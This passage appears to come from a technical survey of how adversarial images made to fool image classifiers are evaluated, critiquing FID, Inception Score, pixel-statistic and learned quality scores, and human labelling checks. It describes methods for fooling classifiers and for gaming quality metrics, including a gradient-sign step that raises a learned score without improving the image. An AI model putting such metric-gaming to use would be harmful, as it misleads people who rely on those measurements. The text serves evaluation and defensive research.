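| ACA | 23.9 | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| AdvDiff-style guidance, random target | 38.3 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff-style guidance, similar target | 38.5 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
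| NatADiff, random target | 26.0 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 43.2 | 51.4 | 95.9 |

"Similar target" means the attacker picks the wrong class whose name is closest in meaning to the right one, such as another breed of dog.

In the middle column, three sets of synthetic adversarial images score as closer to ordinary photographs than the standard clean set does. This does not show that the attacked images are more realistic than photographs. Sample size probably explains part of the difference, since the generated sets have 2,000 images and the standard clean set has 1,000. (A 2026 paper got a similar 57.8 for 1,000 clean photographs.) The choice of photographs may explain some of the rest.

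The ImageNet-A results only partly support NatADiff. With random targets, its images are much closer to the natural mistakes than those from AdvDiff-style guidance, at a distance of 77.3 against 92.4. But DiffAttack's images are slightly closer, although it isn't designed to imitate natural mistakes. With similar targets, NatADiff's images are further away than the clean photographs. Collins and colleagues suggest that DiffAttack, ACA and Natural Color Fool do well because they start from clean photographs, which already have a low distance to ImageNet-A. This is inconsistent with their table, where the clean photographs are at 94.7, further away than the AdvDiff-style images.

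A less favourable explanation is also possible. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that confuse classifiers, and Inception is a classifier, so any attack that confuses Inception might move an image's features towards those of ImageNet-A photographs, whatever the image looks like. The paper doesn't test this.

### When the measuring network is also a target

All of these scores depend on Inception, an ImageNet classifier of the kind the attacks are designed to fool. An attack that transfers to Inception could therefore shift any of them, not only the Inception Score, even if a person would notice no change in the images.

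Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, tested how much a deliberate attack can distort FID. They searched for small pixel changes to ImageNet photographs that would move each one's Inception features as far as possible from their original values. No colour value changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual 8/255 limit. FID between the originals and the altered copies rose from 0 to 7,929, although the two sets look the same. A similar attack, aimed at lowering Inception's confidence in its labels, cut the Inception Score from 250.7 to 2.9.

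They also did the reverse, starting from random noise and adjusting each image until its Inception features matched those of a real photograph. The results still look like noise, but their FID to ImageNet is 1.05, far better than the 12.3 of AdvDiff's unattacked diffusion model, though the set-ups differ. They optimised other noise images to get confident labels, and these had an Inception Score of 136.8, higher than the attacked BigGAN's.

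Those attacks changed pixels directly. A third experiment changed only the latent codes of StyleGAN2, a face generator, which makes it closer to a from-scratch attack. It produced two sets of attacked faces with similar FIDs but very different visual quality. At the generator's normal setting, the attack raised FID from 2.65 to 31.68 and left visible artefacts. At a setting that gives cleaner but less varied faces, the attack raised FID from 21.33 to 34.10, and the faces still looked good.

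Alfarra and colleagues also criticise FID because the cautious setting scores worse than the normal one before any attack. This seems a little unfair, because FID is supposed to penalise a loss of variety. Still, the result means that a high FID is weak evidence of ugly images.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues show that FID can change without any change to the images' pixels. A single linear step turns Inception's 2,048 features into its scores for the ImageNet classes, so FID mostly compares which classes Inception detects in each set of images. In portraits, FID is more sensitive to seat belts and bow ties than to faces, because ImageNet has no class for faces.

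To exploit this, they generated 250,000 faces, searched for sampling weights that lowered FID, and drew 50,000 images using those weights. FID fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, with no obvious improvement in the pictures. KID fell by 88%, even though it is unbiased in small samples. A simpler version, which only matched how often each top label appeared, lowered FID by about 10%.

This matters for attack papers because many of them also select images by a classifier's output. AdvDiff keeps only the images that the victim assigns to the target class, and that filter alone could shift FID a little in either direction. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also suspect that FID becomes unreliable when an ImageNet classifier is used during sampling. They weren't writing about adversarial attacks, but attacks that steer a generator with a victim classifier use one in this way.

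Dai and colleagues attribute drops in the Inception Score to transfer, but their own numbers support this only weakly. AdvDiff transfers least to Inception v3 and loses the least Inception Score, but the other attacks don't follow this pattern. AdvDiffuser fools Inception v3 only 20.0% of the time but loses 46% of its score, while DiffAttack fools it 43.9% of the time and loses 31%. Across the five attacks with both figures, the rank correlation between transfer and score loss is only about 0.1. Part of the reason may be that the Inception Score drops only if the attack makes Inception less confident or its answers less varied, so a confident wrong label does not in itself lower the score.

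NatADiff's experiments provide a better test of whether fooling Inception-v3 inflates FID, although Collins and colleagues don't present them as one. They built each attack once against a ResNet-50 and once against Inception-v3. If fooling Inception-v3 does inflate FID, the second version should score much worse. With AdvDiff-style guidance and random targets, the share of images that fooled Inception-v3 rose from 35.0% to 99.6%, while FID to the validation set rose only from 48.9 to 51.0. For NatADiff with random targets, the share rose from 60.1% to 97.9%, while FID rose only from 66.5 to 66.6.

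This is fairly reassuring. Although a deliberate attack on the score can ruin it, ordinary generated attacks seem to disturb it much less. An important caveat is that the attacked Inception-v3 may not have the same weights as the copy that computes FID, and an attack on one copy can be less effective on another. Researchers could test this for their own images by checking how often the images fool the exact copy of Inception that computes their FID.

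### Replacing Inception

FID can be computed with any network that turns images into lists of numbers, so the obvious remedy is to use a different network. Researchers have proposed using either a version of Inception that resists attacks or networks that were not trained to recognize the ImageNet classes.

Alfarra and colleagues built the first, called R-FID, by training Inception on adversarial examples, which makes its features harder to disturb. They then repeated their pixel attack on the new network. At the same limit of 0.01, the score reached 4.5 instead of 7,929. It also rose steadily as they added more noise or blur to photographs, as a quality score should. The protection is limited, since tripling the allowed change raised the score to 264.6.

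Their test with latent codes is harder to interpret. They report that the attack raised R-FID by 44% and FID by 1,000%, but the scores they list work out to rises of 30% for R-FID and 60% for FID at the cautious setting, and 79% and roughly 1,100% at the normal one. R-FID's percentage rise also looks smaller because its starting score is so high, at 88.1 for the normal setting. In points, it rose more than FID did. The better argument for R-FID is that the images that raised it had obvious damage. Both versions of R-FID that they tested still rank the cleaner, less varied faces as worse than the normal ones, so R-FID, like FID, mixes quality and variety.

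The second kind of replacement includes CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and SwAV and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used CLIP and SwAV to check their resampled faces. Resampling had lowered ordinary FID by 66%, but it lowered the CLIP version by 4% and the SwAV version by 13%. It lowered a version based on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, by 37%, which supports their view that ImageNet training causes the larger drops.

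They also compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, a generator trained with help from an ImageNet classifier. The two had similar FIDs, but Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and an earlier study had found that people preferred StyleGAN2. The CLIP version of FID also gave StyleGAN2 the better score. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only one pair of generators and one kind of image, and it didn't involve an adversarial attack. They call the alternative features a partial solution and recommend them as a check on FID.

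In a 2026 study of sample size, Chen and colleagues computed the distance for seven ImageNet generators using Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP features. Their corrected estimates had the lowest average error at 50,000 images for all three networks, so the correction also works with the newer features. They didn't compare any of the scores with human judgement.

CLIP and DINOv2 may still be vulnerable to adversarial images, because learning without labels doesn't teach a network to resist attacks. Dai and colleagues tested their AdvDiff images on BEiT, a classifier whose early training used no labels. The images fooled BEiT 78.8% of the time, compared with 14.9% for Inception v3. The BEiT figures need some caution, as the paper gives DiffAttack's success rate against it as 78.0% in one table and 38.6% in another. A network may also look robust only because attackers haven't targeted it yet. Using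 two or three unrelated networks would be more informative than replacing Inception with any single one, because damage that people can see should usually show up in all of them, while a change that appears only in Inception's features is suspicious.

### What a set distance hides about single images

FID cannot score a single image. To find which parts of an image affected FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had to add the image to 49,999 others and see how the FID of the whole set changed. One bad image barely changes FID. In the single-feature example, if 1,000 generated images match the photographs perfectly, moving one of them five standard deviations away from the average raises FID from 0 to about 0.0007.

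Very different kinds of damage can also produce nearly the same score. Shifting every image in that example by half a unit gives an FID of 0.25, and perhaps nobody would notice such a slight change. Shifting only 5% of the images, but by six units, gives about 0.24, even though one image in twenty is now badly wrong. That difference would matter a great deal to someone who has to get a single image past a human guard.

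FID also does not measure whether each image shows what the attacker asked for. If an attacker requests 500 mushrooms and 500 snails, and the generator produces a snail for every mushroom request and a mushroom for every snail request, every image has the wrong content. FID, KID, the Inception Score, precision and recall would not change, because the set as a whole is the same.

NatADiff has a setting that controls how strongly the generator mixes in features of the wrong class. As Collins and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5, FID to the validation set improved from 67.7 to 61.7, the Inception Score improved from 26.1 to 32.0, and the attack success rate rose. But at high values, some images showed objects from both classes side by side, and others had turned into the wrong class. The scores did not reflect these failures, which Collins and colleagues found by looking at the images. They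 kept the setting at 0.2.

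## Quality scores for single images

Single-image quality scores give each picture its own number, unlike FID. Engineers developed many of them to check compression, transmission and image repair, where the usual problems are blur, noise and lost data. Attack papers now use them for a different purpose, as evidence that a picture looks natural.

### Scores that compare an image with its original

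The simplest full-reference score is PSNR, which puts the average squared pixel error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

SSIM compares small windows of the two images, using their average brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

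The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. Higher is better for both scores, and two identical images have an SSIM of 1.

Suppose a patch has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 9. Making every pixel 8 levels brighter gives an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of 30.1. Randomly adding or subtracting 8 at each pixel gives the same PSNR but makes the patch look grainy. The SSIM is 0.997 for the brighter patch but about 0.78 for the grainy one.

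LPIPS runs both images through an image-recognition network and adds up the differences between their features at several layers, with weights tuned to human judgements of similarity. Lower scores are better. TOPIQ also compares network features, but it uses the high-level ones, which reflect what the picture shows, to give more weight to the local damage that matters most.

*No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) points out that full-reference scores arguably measure only fidelity to a reference, not quality. If an attack sharpens a blurry original photograph, the scores get worse.

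For a from-scratch attack, a full-reference score means nothing until someone picks a reference. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, picked the generator's own unattacked output. VENOM is a diffusion attack that can edit a photograph or make a new image from a text prompt. It pushes the image towards the wrong class during denoising and normally stops pushing once the victim is fooled. For each new image, they also ran the generator from the same starting noise without the attack, and compared the two pictures. They reimplemented two of the rival attacks on the same version of Stable Diffusion and made 2,330 images, five for each of 466 classes:

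| Attack | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SD-NAE | 0.250 | 0.560 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 0.848 |
| AdvDiffuser | 0.787 | 0.161 | 21.3 | 44.4 | 0.877 |
| AdvDiff | 0.854 | 0.076 | 34.3 | 30.2 | 0.869 |
| VENOM | 0.877 | 0.058 | 14.5 | 41.1 | 0.879 |

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its text prompt.

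SSIM and LPIPS here measure how much the attack changed the generator's picture. SD-NAE alters the encoding of the prompt, which can change the whole composition, so its pictures could be flawless despite an SSIM of 0.250.

The FID column measures distance from the same benign images, a comparison that Dai and colleagues left out for AdvDiff. Pairing the images by starting noise probably makes this distance smaller than it would be between two independent sets. VENOM adds the on-off switch to the basic attack and smooths the push from step to step, which together lower the FID from 36.1 to 14.5.

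The table gives less reason to think that these scores detect invalid images. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report that SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser produced invalid images in nearly half of cases. Yet those two attacks have the highest Inception Scores, and AdvDiffuser's CLIP score is only 0.002 below VENOM's.

### Scores based on pixel statistics

BRISQUE and NIQE, two of the oldest no-reference scores still in use, rely on the fact that pixel brightness values in a photograph roughly follow a bell curve once each is adjusted for the average brightness and contrast of its surroundings. Blur, noise and compression each distort that curve in a characteristic way.

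BRISQUE, which Mittal and colleagues introduced, works in five steps:

1. Normalise the brightness $I$ of each pixel, using the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a 7-by-7 window around it. The constant $C = 1$ avoids division by zero in flat areas such as clear sky:

$$\hat{I} = \frac{I - \mu}{\sigma + C}$$

2. Fit a generalised Gaussian curve to the histogram of these values:

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta\,\Gamma(1/\alpha)} \exp\left(-\left(\frac{|x|}{\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

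Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, $\beta$ sets the width and $\alpha$ sets the shape. The curve is an ordinary bell curve when $\alpha = 2$ and a Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, when $\alpha = 1$. BRISQUE keeps the shape and the variance.
3. Multiply each normalised value by its neighbour's value in each of four directions, and fit an asymmetric version of the curve to each set of products. This gives 16 more numbers.
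4. Repeat these steps at half the resolution, for a total of 36 numbers.
5. Convert the 36 numbers into a score with a regression trained on human ratings.

The ratings came from a database of 779 damaged versions of 29 photographs. The damage was noise, blur, transmission errors or one of two types of JPEG compression. Lower scores are better.

NIQE uses similar numbers but no human ratings. It fits one multivariate Gaussian, with average $\nu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$, to the features of undistorted photographs, and another to patches of the test image. The score is the distance between them:

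$$D = \sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^{T}\left(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu_1-\nu_2)}$$

Like FID, NIQE compares two Gaussians, but it compares one image with a collection and uses pixel statistics instead of Inception features.

Smoothing part of an image can change these scores. For example, a photograph might be half grass and half brickwork, with a local standard deviation of 9 in both halves. The normalised values then have a standard deviation of $9/(9+1) = 0.9$ everywhere, and if they follow a bell curve, $\alpha$ is 2. If an edit smooths the grass until its local standard deviation is 1, the standard deviation of the normalised values there falls to $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, while the brickwork stays at 0.9. The combined histogram has a tall peak from the grass and long tails from the brickwork, and the best-fitting $\alpha$ falls to about 1.5, halfway to the Laplacian value of 1. Mittal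 and colleagues saw the same shift in photographs they blurred.

A simplified NIQE could use only $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ averages 2 in undistorted photographs and both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 0.5 change in $\alpha$ from smoothing raises the score from 0 to $0.5/0.25 = 2$.

Sharpening can do the reverse and give the edited picture a better score than the original photograph. If the grass was soft in the photograph, the photograph scores 2. A generator that repaints the grass with crisp blades brings the score back to 0, although the camera never recorded those blades. Simply increasing the contrast has much less effect, because the formula divides by local contrast. Doubling the standard deviation from 9 to 18 raises the normalised value only from 0.90 to 0.95.

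Neither score measures anything larger than a small neighbourhood of pixels. A lizard with five legs can have ordinary pixel statistics, and so can the second aircraft that ACA added to a photograph. Mittal and colleagues define a natural image as one captured by an optical camera and not processed on a computer. No generated image meets that definition, but BRISQUE cannot detect where an image came from.

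There is also little reason to expect BRISQUE to rate generators' mistakes well. Its scores track human ratings closely for the five kinds of damage it was trained on, but none of these resembles a melted texture or a misplaced limb. When Mittal and colleagues tested it on a second database, they used only four of those kinds and left out the one computer-made picture.

### Scores learned from human ratings

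Newer no-reference scores come from neural networks trained to predict how people would rate an image. The meaning of such a score depends on the question the raters answered, which attack papers rarely explain.

| Scorer | Images rated | What the raters did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIMA and MUSIQ, aesthetic versions | AVA: about 255,000 entries to online photography contests | Amateur photographers scored each entry from 1 to 10, about 200 of them per photograph |
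| MUSIQ, technical version | KonIQ-10k: 10,073 photographs from a public collection | Crowd workers rated technical quality on a five-point scale, 120 ratings per photograph |
| NIMA, technical version | TID2013: 3,000 damaged versions of 25 images | Observers picked the better of two damaged versions and could look at the original |

*NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) distinguishes technical quality (freedom from noise, blur and compression artefacts) from aesthetic quality (emotion and beauty). Talebi and Milanfar take a classifier trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer with ten outputs, one for each possible rating, and train it to predict what share of people would give each rating. The score is the average of the predicted ratings, so a picture that everyone rates 5 or 6 can get the same score as one that people either love or hate.

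The contest ratings are a particularly odd basis for judging realism, because voters weren't deciding whether the entries were real photographs. Each entry belonged to one of nearly 900 contests, each with its own theme. Talebi and Milanfar show a "Travel" entry with an average rating of 2.62 and an "Extreme super moon" entry with 7.84.

*MUSIQ* (2021) describes a network that processes a picture at its full size and at two smaller sizes, and that is also first trained on ImageNet. Separate versions were trained on different sets of ratings, so a MUSIQ score is ambiguous unless the version is named. The version for technical quality uses ratings from *KonIQ-10k* (2019), for which Hosu, Lin and colleagues wanted photographs with the kinds of damage found on the internet. They sampled from about ten million photographs to cover a wide range of sharpness, colour and other indicators, and told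 their 1,459 crowd workers which defects to look for.

HyperIQA and TReS also predict quality. HyperIQA uses one network to set the final layers of another according to the picture's content, while TReS combines local features with features of the whole image. The ACA paper specifies which ratings its copies of NIMA and MUSIQ were trained on, but does not do so for HyperIQA or TReS.

Even when raters judge technical quality, they don't always prefer the image closest to the original. In an example from TID2013, two versions with stretched contrast scored 6.80 and 6.69 out of 9, while the other three contrast changes scored between 3.88 and 5.67. The observers favoured the more dramatic versions even though they could see the original. A network trained on such choices will sometimes rate an edited photograph above the untouched one, in line with what people prefer.

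Using several aesthetic scorers may add less evidence than it seems to. *AesDistill* (2026), a paper on improving colour in photographs, compares twelve scorers, at least ten of which were trained wholly or partly on AVA. These include NIMA, MUSIQ and two versions of TOPIQ. If the contest voters behind AVA's ratings liked saturated sunsets, all ten could rate such images higher.

### Attacked images that score above photographs

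In the 2023 ACA paper, Chen and colleagues scored a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the versions made by nine attacks. They also scored copies that they had encoded into Stable Diffusion and decoded again without an attack. Higher is better in every column:

| Images | NIMA (AVA) | HyperIQA | MUSIQ (AVA) | MUSIQ (KonIQ) | TReS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean photographs | 5.15 | 0.667 | 4.07 | 52.66 | 82.01 |
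| Encoded and decoded, no attack | 5.15 | 0.672 | 4.08 | 52.55 | 81.80 |
| ACA | 5.54 | 0.691 | 4.37 | 56.08 | 85.11 |
| ColorFool | 5.24 | 0.662 | 4.05 | 52.27 | 78.54 |
| ReColorAdv | 5.07 | 0.668 | 3.97 | 51.08 | 80.32 |
| Natural Color Fool | 4.96 | 0.634 | 3.87 | 50.33 | 74.10 |
| Texture attack of Bhattad and colleagues | 4.83 | 0.525 | 3.78 | 44.71 | 67.07 |

ACA's images score higher than the clean photographs on all five measures. Two other attacks score higher on one measure each. ColorFool, which makes its strongest colour changes where people are less sensitive to them, scores higher on NIMA. ReColorAdv scores higher on HyperIQA, but only by 0.001, less than the 0.005 that encoding and decoding added without any attack. Chen and colleagues write that ColorFool's quality equals or exceeds that of clean images, but this is generous because its TReS score is 3.5 points lower.

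Encoding a photograph and decoding it again changed the scores very little, so passing through Stable Diffusion doesn't alone explain ACA's lead. The gain appears only when the attack changes the photograph's encoding. That fits one of Chen and colleagues' explanations, that Stable Diffusion makes very good-looking pictures. An exact reconstruction keeps the photograph's flaws, but Stable Diffusion can remove them when the encoding changes.

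However, Chen and colleagues did not include a useful control. They could have moved each encoding by the same amount in a random direction and scored the resulting images. If those images also scored better than the photographs, the improvement would be due to the generator and would not be evidence in favour of the attack.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that the scorers learned from aesthetic collections containing retouched photographs, and that ACA's edits resemble retouching. This is plausible for the two AVA columns but less plausible for KonIQ-10k, which they describe as an aesthetic collection, because Hosu and colleagues asked about technical quality. The 3.4-point rise in the KonIQ-10k column suggests that ACA's pictures have fewer visible defects than the originals. ImageNet contains many small and badly lit photographs, so there was room for improvement.

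In the NIMA column, the clean ImageNet photographs score 5.15 and ACA's versions score 5.54. AVA's contest entries average about 5.5, so the clean photographs score somewhat worse than a typical entry and ACA's versions score about the same as one. The gain of 0.39 is much smaller than the usual standard deviation of voters' ratings of the same picture, which is about 1.4. But NIMA's predictions tend to cluster near the average, so a shift of 0.39 across a whole set of images is probably not trivial.

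These scores don't show that ACA's images are more realistic than photographs. If they measured realism, untouched photographs should be at or near the top, and they aren't. A product shot can be sharp, well lit and attractive even if it looks obviously computer-made, and a genuine snapshot can be dark and blurred. The scores also don't measure whether the picture still shows the right thing. Chen and colleagues include examples in which ACA changed the main subject, which the five columns would not reveal.

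A large drop in a quality score is more informative than a rise. The texture attack lowers its images' TReS scores by 15 points and their HyperIQA scores by about a fifth. These drops suggest visible damage, although an ugly but believable surface could also cause them.

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report only one no-reference quality score, TReS, for VENOM's edits of photographs. VENOM scores 66.3 when it aims for a chosen wrong label and 61.0 when it accepts any wrong label, compared with 63.8 for DiffAttack and 60.6 for AdvDiff. The paper gives no score for the clean photographs, so the results can be used to rank the attacks but not to compare their images with the originals.

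The clean score of 82.0 from the ACA paper is probably not a valid baseline for VENOM, even though both papers appear to use the same set of photographs. By that standard, VENOM's edits would be slightly worse than the texture attack's, at 67.1, but Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues describe VENOM's edits as almost identical to the originals. A difference in image size or software seems a more likely explanation. A row for clean photographs in VENOM's results would have settled the question.

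### Raising a score without improving the picture

A learned scorer is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it in the same way as a classifier. The basic method takes an image $I$, finds the direction in which each pixel raises the score $q$, and takes a small step of size $\epsilon$:

$$I' = I + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_I\, q(I))$$

In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) ran nine attacks of this general kind against 15 no-reference scorers. Some attacks took one step and others took many. Three added the same pattern, prepared in advance, to every image. Two were designed to hide the change, for example by placing it in textured areas.

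To make the scorers comparable, each one's results were rescaled so that its values for unattacked images ran from 0 to 1. An average gain of 0.5 is therefore half the distance between the worst and best scores for unattacked images. The last two columns below give the energy distance between the scores before and after an attack, which is near zero when the attack has no effect and negative when it lowers the scores.

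| Scorer | Average gain, all attacks | Energy distance, one pattern optimised for all images | Energy distance, many steps on each image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MANIQA (smallest gain) | 0.10 | −0.39 | 1.40 |
| NIMA | 0.17 | −0.02 | 1.20 |
| HyperIQA | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.37 |
| TReS | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.22 |
| FPR (largest gain) | 2.59 | 1.71 | 3.34 |

Antsiferova and colleagues conclude that every scorer is vulnerable but that some, including MANIQA and NIMA, are safer. The average gain in score overstates how safe these are. MANIQA has the lowest average partly because the ready-made patterns reduced its scores, and these failed attacks offset the successful ones. MANIQA did worse than NIMA and TReS against the attack that takes many steps on each image.

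Under the definition Antsiferova and colleagues use, an energy distance of $E$ also means that scores moved by at least $E^2/2$ on average. For the many-step attack, the average shift was therefore at least 0.72 for NIMA, 0.75 for TReS and 0.93 for HyperIQA. The attack typically raised an image's score by most of the width of the range for clean images, or by more. The attacked images lost some quality, and every scorer became easier to fool as the attacker was allowed to do more damage.

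Another weakness of TReS is that one fixed pattern raised its scores substantially but hardly affected NIMA or HyperIQA. This matters for attack papers because a generator that leaves the same faint texture on all its images might gain or lose TReS points for that reason alone. Nobody has shown that this happens with ACA or VENOM.

Learned full-reference scores have the same problem. Antsiferova and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ghildyal and Liu, which found that changes too small for people to notice can make these scores, including LPIPS, misleading. Changes designed to manipulate LPIPS also affected other scores. The learned scores were less robust than the traditional ones, although they are more accurate on ordinary distortions. PSNR is crude but hard to manipulate this way, because changing any pixel of a perfect copy can only lower it.

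Unrestricted attacks target a classifier, not a quality scorer, so these results suggest what could happen but don't measure what did. The attacks could transfer to NIMA and MUSIQ because both scorers, like the victim classifiers, start from ImageNet training. In ACA's own comparison, however, six of the other eight attacks lowered all five scores, which is some evidence that fooling a classifier doesn't automatically raise quality scores. The danger would be much greater if an attacker included a quality score in the attack's objective, or tried many settings and kept the one with the best score.

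Antsiferova and colleagues noticed that the more robust scorers tend to crop or resize the image first, which can disrupt a change designed to manipulate the score. But shrinking an image can also remove fine artefacts that a realism test should catch. E-LPIPS, a variant of LPIPS, averages the score over many random transformations of the images, so a change has to work under all of them.

*BiRQA*, a 2026 paper on robust quality assessment, cites gradient-norm regularisation, which trains a scorer so that small pixel changes change its score only slightly. It also cites purification, in which a diffusion model removes adversarial changes from an image. Purification would be a poor choice for judging adversarial images, because the scorer would then rate the cleaned image, not the one the attacker made.

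For an editing attack, an easier safeguard is to track PSNR and SSIM alongside the learned scores, as Antsiferova and colleagues did. If a learned score rises while both of these fall, the image is worth checking by eye, because the edit may have repaired a bad photograph or may have raised the score without improving the image.

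## People asked what the image shows

Quality scores cannot detect flipped labels, where the generator produces an image of a different class than intended and the victim classifier labels it correctly. The standard way to detect them is to show people the image and ask what it is. This question tests label preservation, and researchers have asked it in very different ways.

### Digits and faces

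Song and colleagues, who generated images with a type of GAN called an AC-GAN, ran the most thorough early check. They chose handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces sorted into female and male (CelebA) because they expected workers to find these less ambiguous than datasets with more complicated labels.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each image by clicking one of the possible classes, or "N/A" if the image did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote became the true label. In a control run on ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels, so the workers could do the task.

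For each of two certified classifiers, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of every digit and kept going until the classifier got all of them wrong. The workers' votes then brought the success rate down from 100%:

| Intended digit | Success after human check, weaker classifier | Success after human check, stronger classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| 7 | 80.8% | 81.4% |
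| 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| All ten digits | 86.6% | 88.8% |

Of the 1,000 images that should show a 1 and that fool the stronger classifier, the workers saw a 1 in only 573, so the success rate for this digit is 57.3%. The other 427 have to stay in the total, because a paper that removed them from both the successes and the attempts would again report 100%.

The 427 rejected images are a mixture. If people see a 7 and the classifier also predicts "7", the label has flipped and the classifier is right. If it predicts "4" instead, it is still wrong, and the image still meets the 2018 definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. Other images may be scribbles that the workers marked "N/A". The published rates don't separate these cases, so they slightly understate how often the classifier was wrong.

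The attack's settings may explain some of the failures. Song and colleagues gave the helper classifier's term a weight of zero in all the MNIST attacks, so only the generator's label input and the penalty for moving away from the starting code kept each image looking like its intended digit.

They also attacked classifiers trained on adversarial examples, this time aiming for a chosen wrong label. After the human check, success rates ranged from 84.2% to 91.6% across the digits, house numbers and faces, with or without a little noise added to the image.

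Flipped labels distort measurements of transfer more, because a competent classifier is counted as wrong when it correctly labels an image that shows something else. Song and colleagues avoided this by testing other classifiers only on images that had passed the human vote. An ordinary network classified 95.1% of those digits correctly, so only 4.9% transferred. The attack's success rate after checking was 85.2%, so out of 1,000 images, 852 were valid and about 42 of those fooled the ordinary network. If that network also gave a different label to the 148 invalid images, the transfer rate without the vote would appear to be 190 in 1,000, or 19%, nearly four times the real figure.

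A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. All five workers chose the same label for only about 40 to 55% of the adversarial images, depending on the collection. Ambiguous images could explain this, but so could careless mistakes. If each worker were independently right 87% of the time, all five would be right on half the images and the majority on 98%. Song and colleagues give only the majority result for the control digits, so it's hard to tell which explanation is better.

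### Two classes that people do not confuse

The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018 deals with ambiguity by choosing an easier question and a stricter vote. Brown and colleagues wanted a task where people can reliably label any picture and current models make no mistakes on ordinary test images, but which still requires machine learning. (Reversing a string of text would fail the last condition, because a few lines of ordinary code can do it.)

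At least three paid judges review each submitted image. An image is accepted as a bicycle only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for a bicycle and "definitely no" for a bird, and each of these answers includes a statement of confidence that no other judge will disagree. The bicycle must fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Song and colleagues' workers were unanimous on at most about 55% of images, so their success rates could not have exceeded that under a rule like this.

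The detailed instructions also exclude drawings, paintings and toys, so a clean drawing of a bicycle would not win. They do accept a photorealistic computer rendering, so the judges check that the object looks like a real bicycle, but not that a camera took the picture.

The classifier may abstain on any image the attacker submits, and loses only if it confidently gives the wrong answer. To stop it from abstaining on everything, it must correctly classify at least 80% of a set of clean images. A defender who finds an accepted image ambiguous can appeal to a review board, which can ask more judges or decide for itself.

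This checking is slow, and the contest allows each team only ten attacks a day. Song and colleagues' test of the two certified classifiers needed 100,000 individual judgements. The contest also provides little evidence about finer distinctions. A classifier that never mistakes a bird for a bicycle may still confuse dog breeds, and most ImageNet attacks exploit errors closer to that kind.

### Test generators and automatic checks

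Software engineers have the same problem when they generate images to find faults in a classifier. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares five tools that generate such images. It counts an image as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels, and it separately checks whether that label is still the original one.

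Each tool made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, all starting from the digit 5, and four of the tools also made 20 ImageNet pictures starting from pizza. Two of 220 crowd workers labelled each image. For digits, they could choose any of the ten classes or say that the image was not a digit. For ImageNet pictures, they chose between pizza, the classifier's answer, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects", because a list of all 1,000 classes would have been unmanageable. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two workers disagreed about validity.

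Two of the tools use generative models. Sinvad adds random values to the latent code, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generator's early layers:

| Tool and images | Workers agreed about validity | Valid, where they agreed | Original label kept, among valid images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinvad, handwritten digits | 96% | 100% | 58% |
| Feature Perturbations, handwritten digits | 94% | 99% | 54% |
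| Sinvad, house numbers | 74% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations, house numbers | 75% | 81% | 46% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sinvad's house numbers are an extreme case of label flipping. People recognised most of them as house numbers but confirmed only about six of the 100 images as 5s. Its 83% on ImageNet is much higher but is based on only six pictures. The workers agreed on ten of the 20 pictures, called six of those valid, and saw pizza in five of the six. Riccio and Tonella think Feature Perturbations did better because it keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, while Sinvad does not.

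The attack may be only part of the reason house-number images lost their labels. DLFuzz, a tool that adds only slight pixel noise, kept the label on just 50% of its valid house-number images, and slight noise shouldn't often turn a 5 into another digit. The photographs are tiny and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may misread the originals too. The surveys compared the tools with one another but not with unaltered house numbers.

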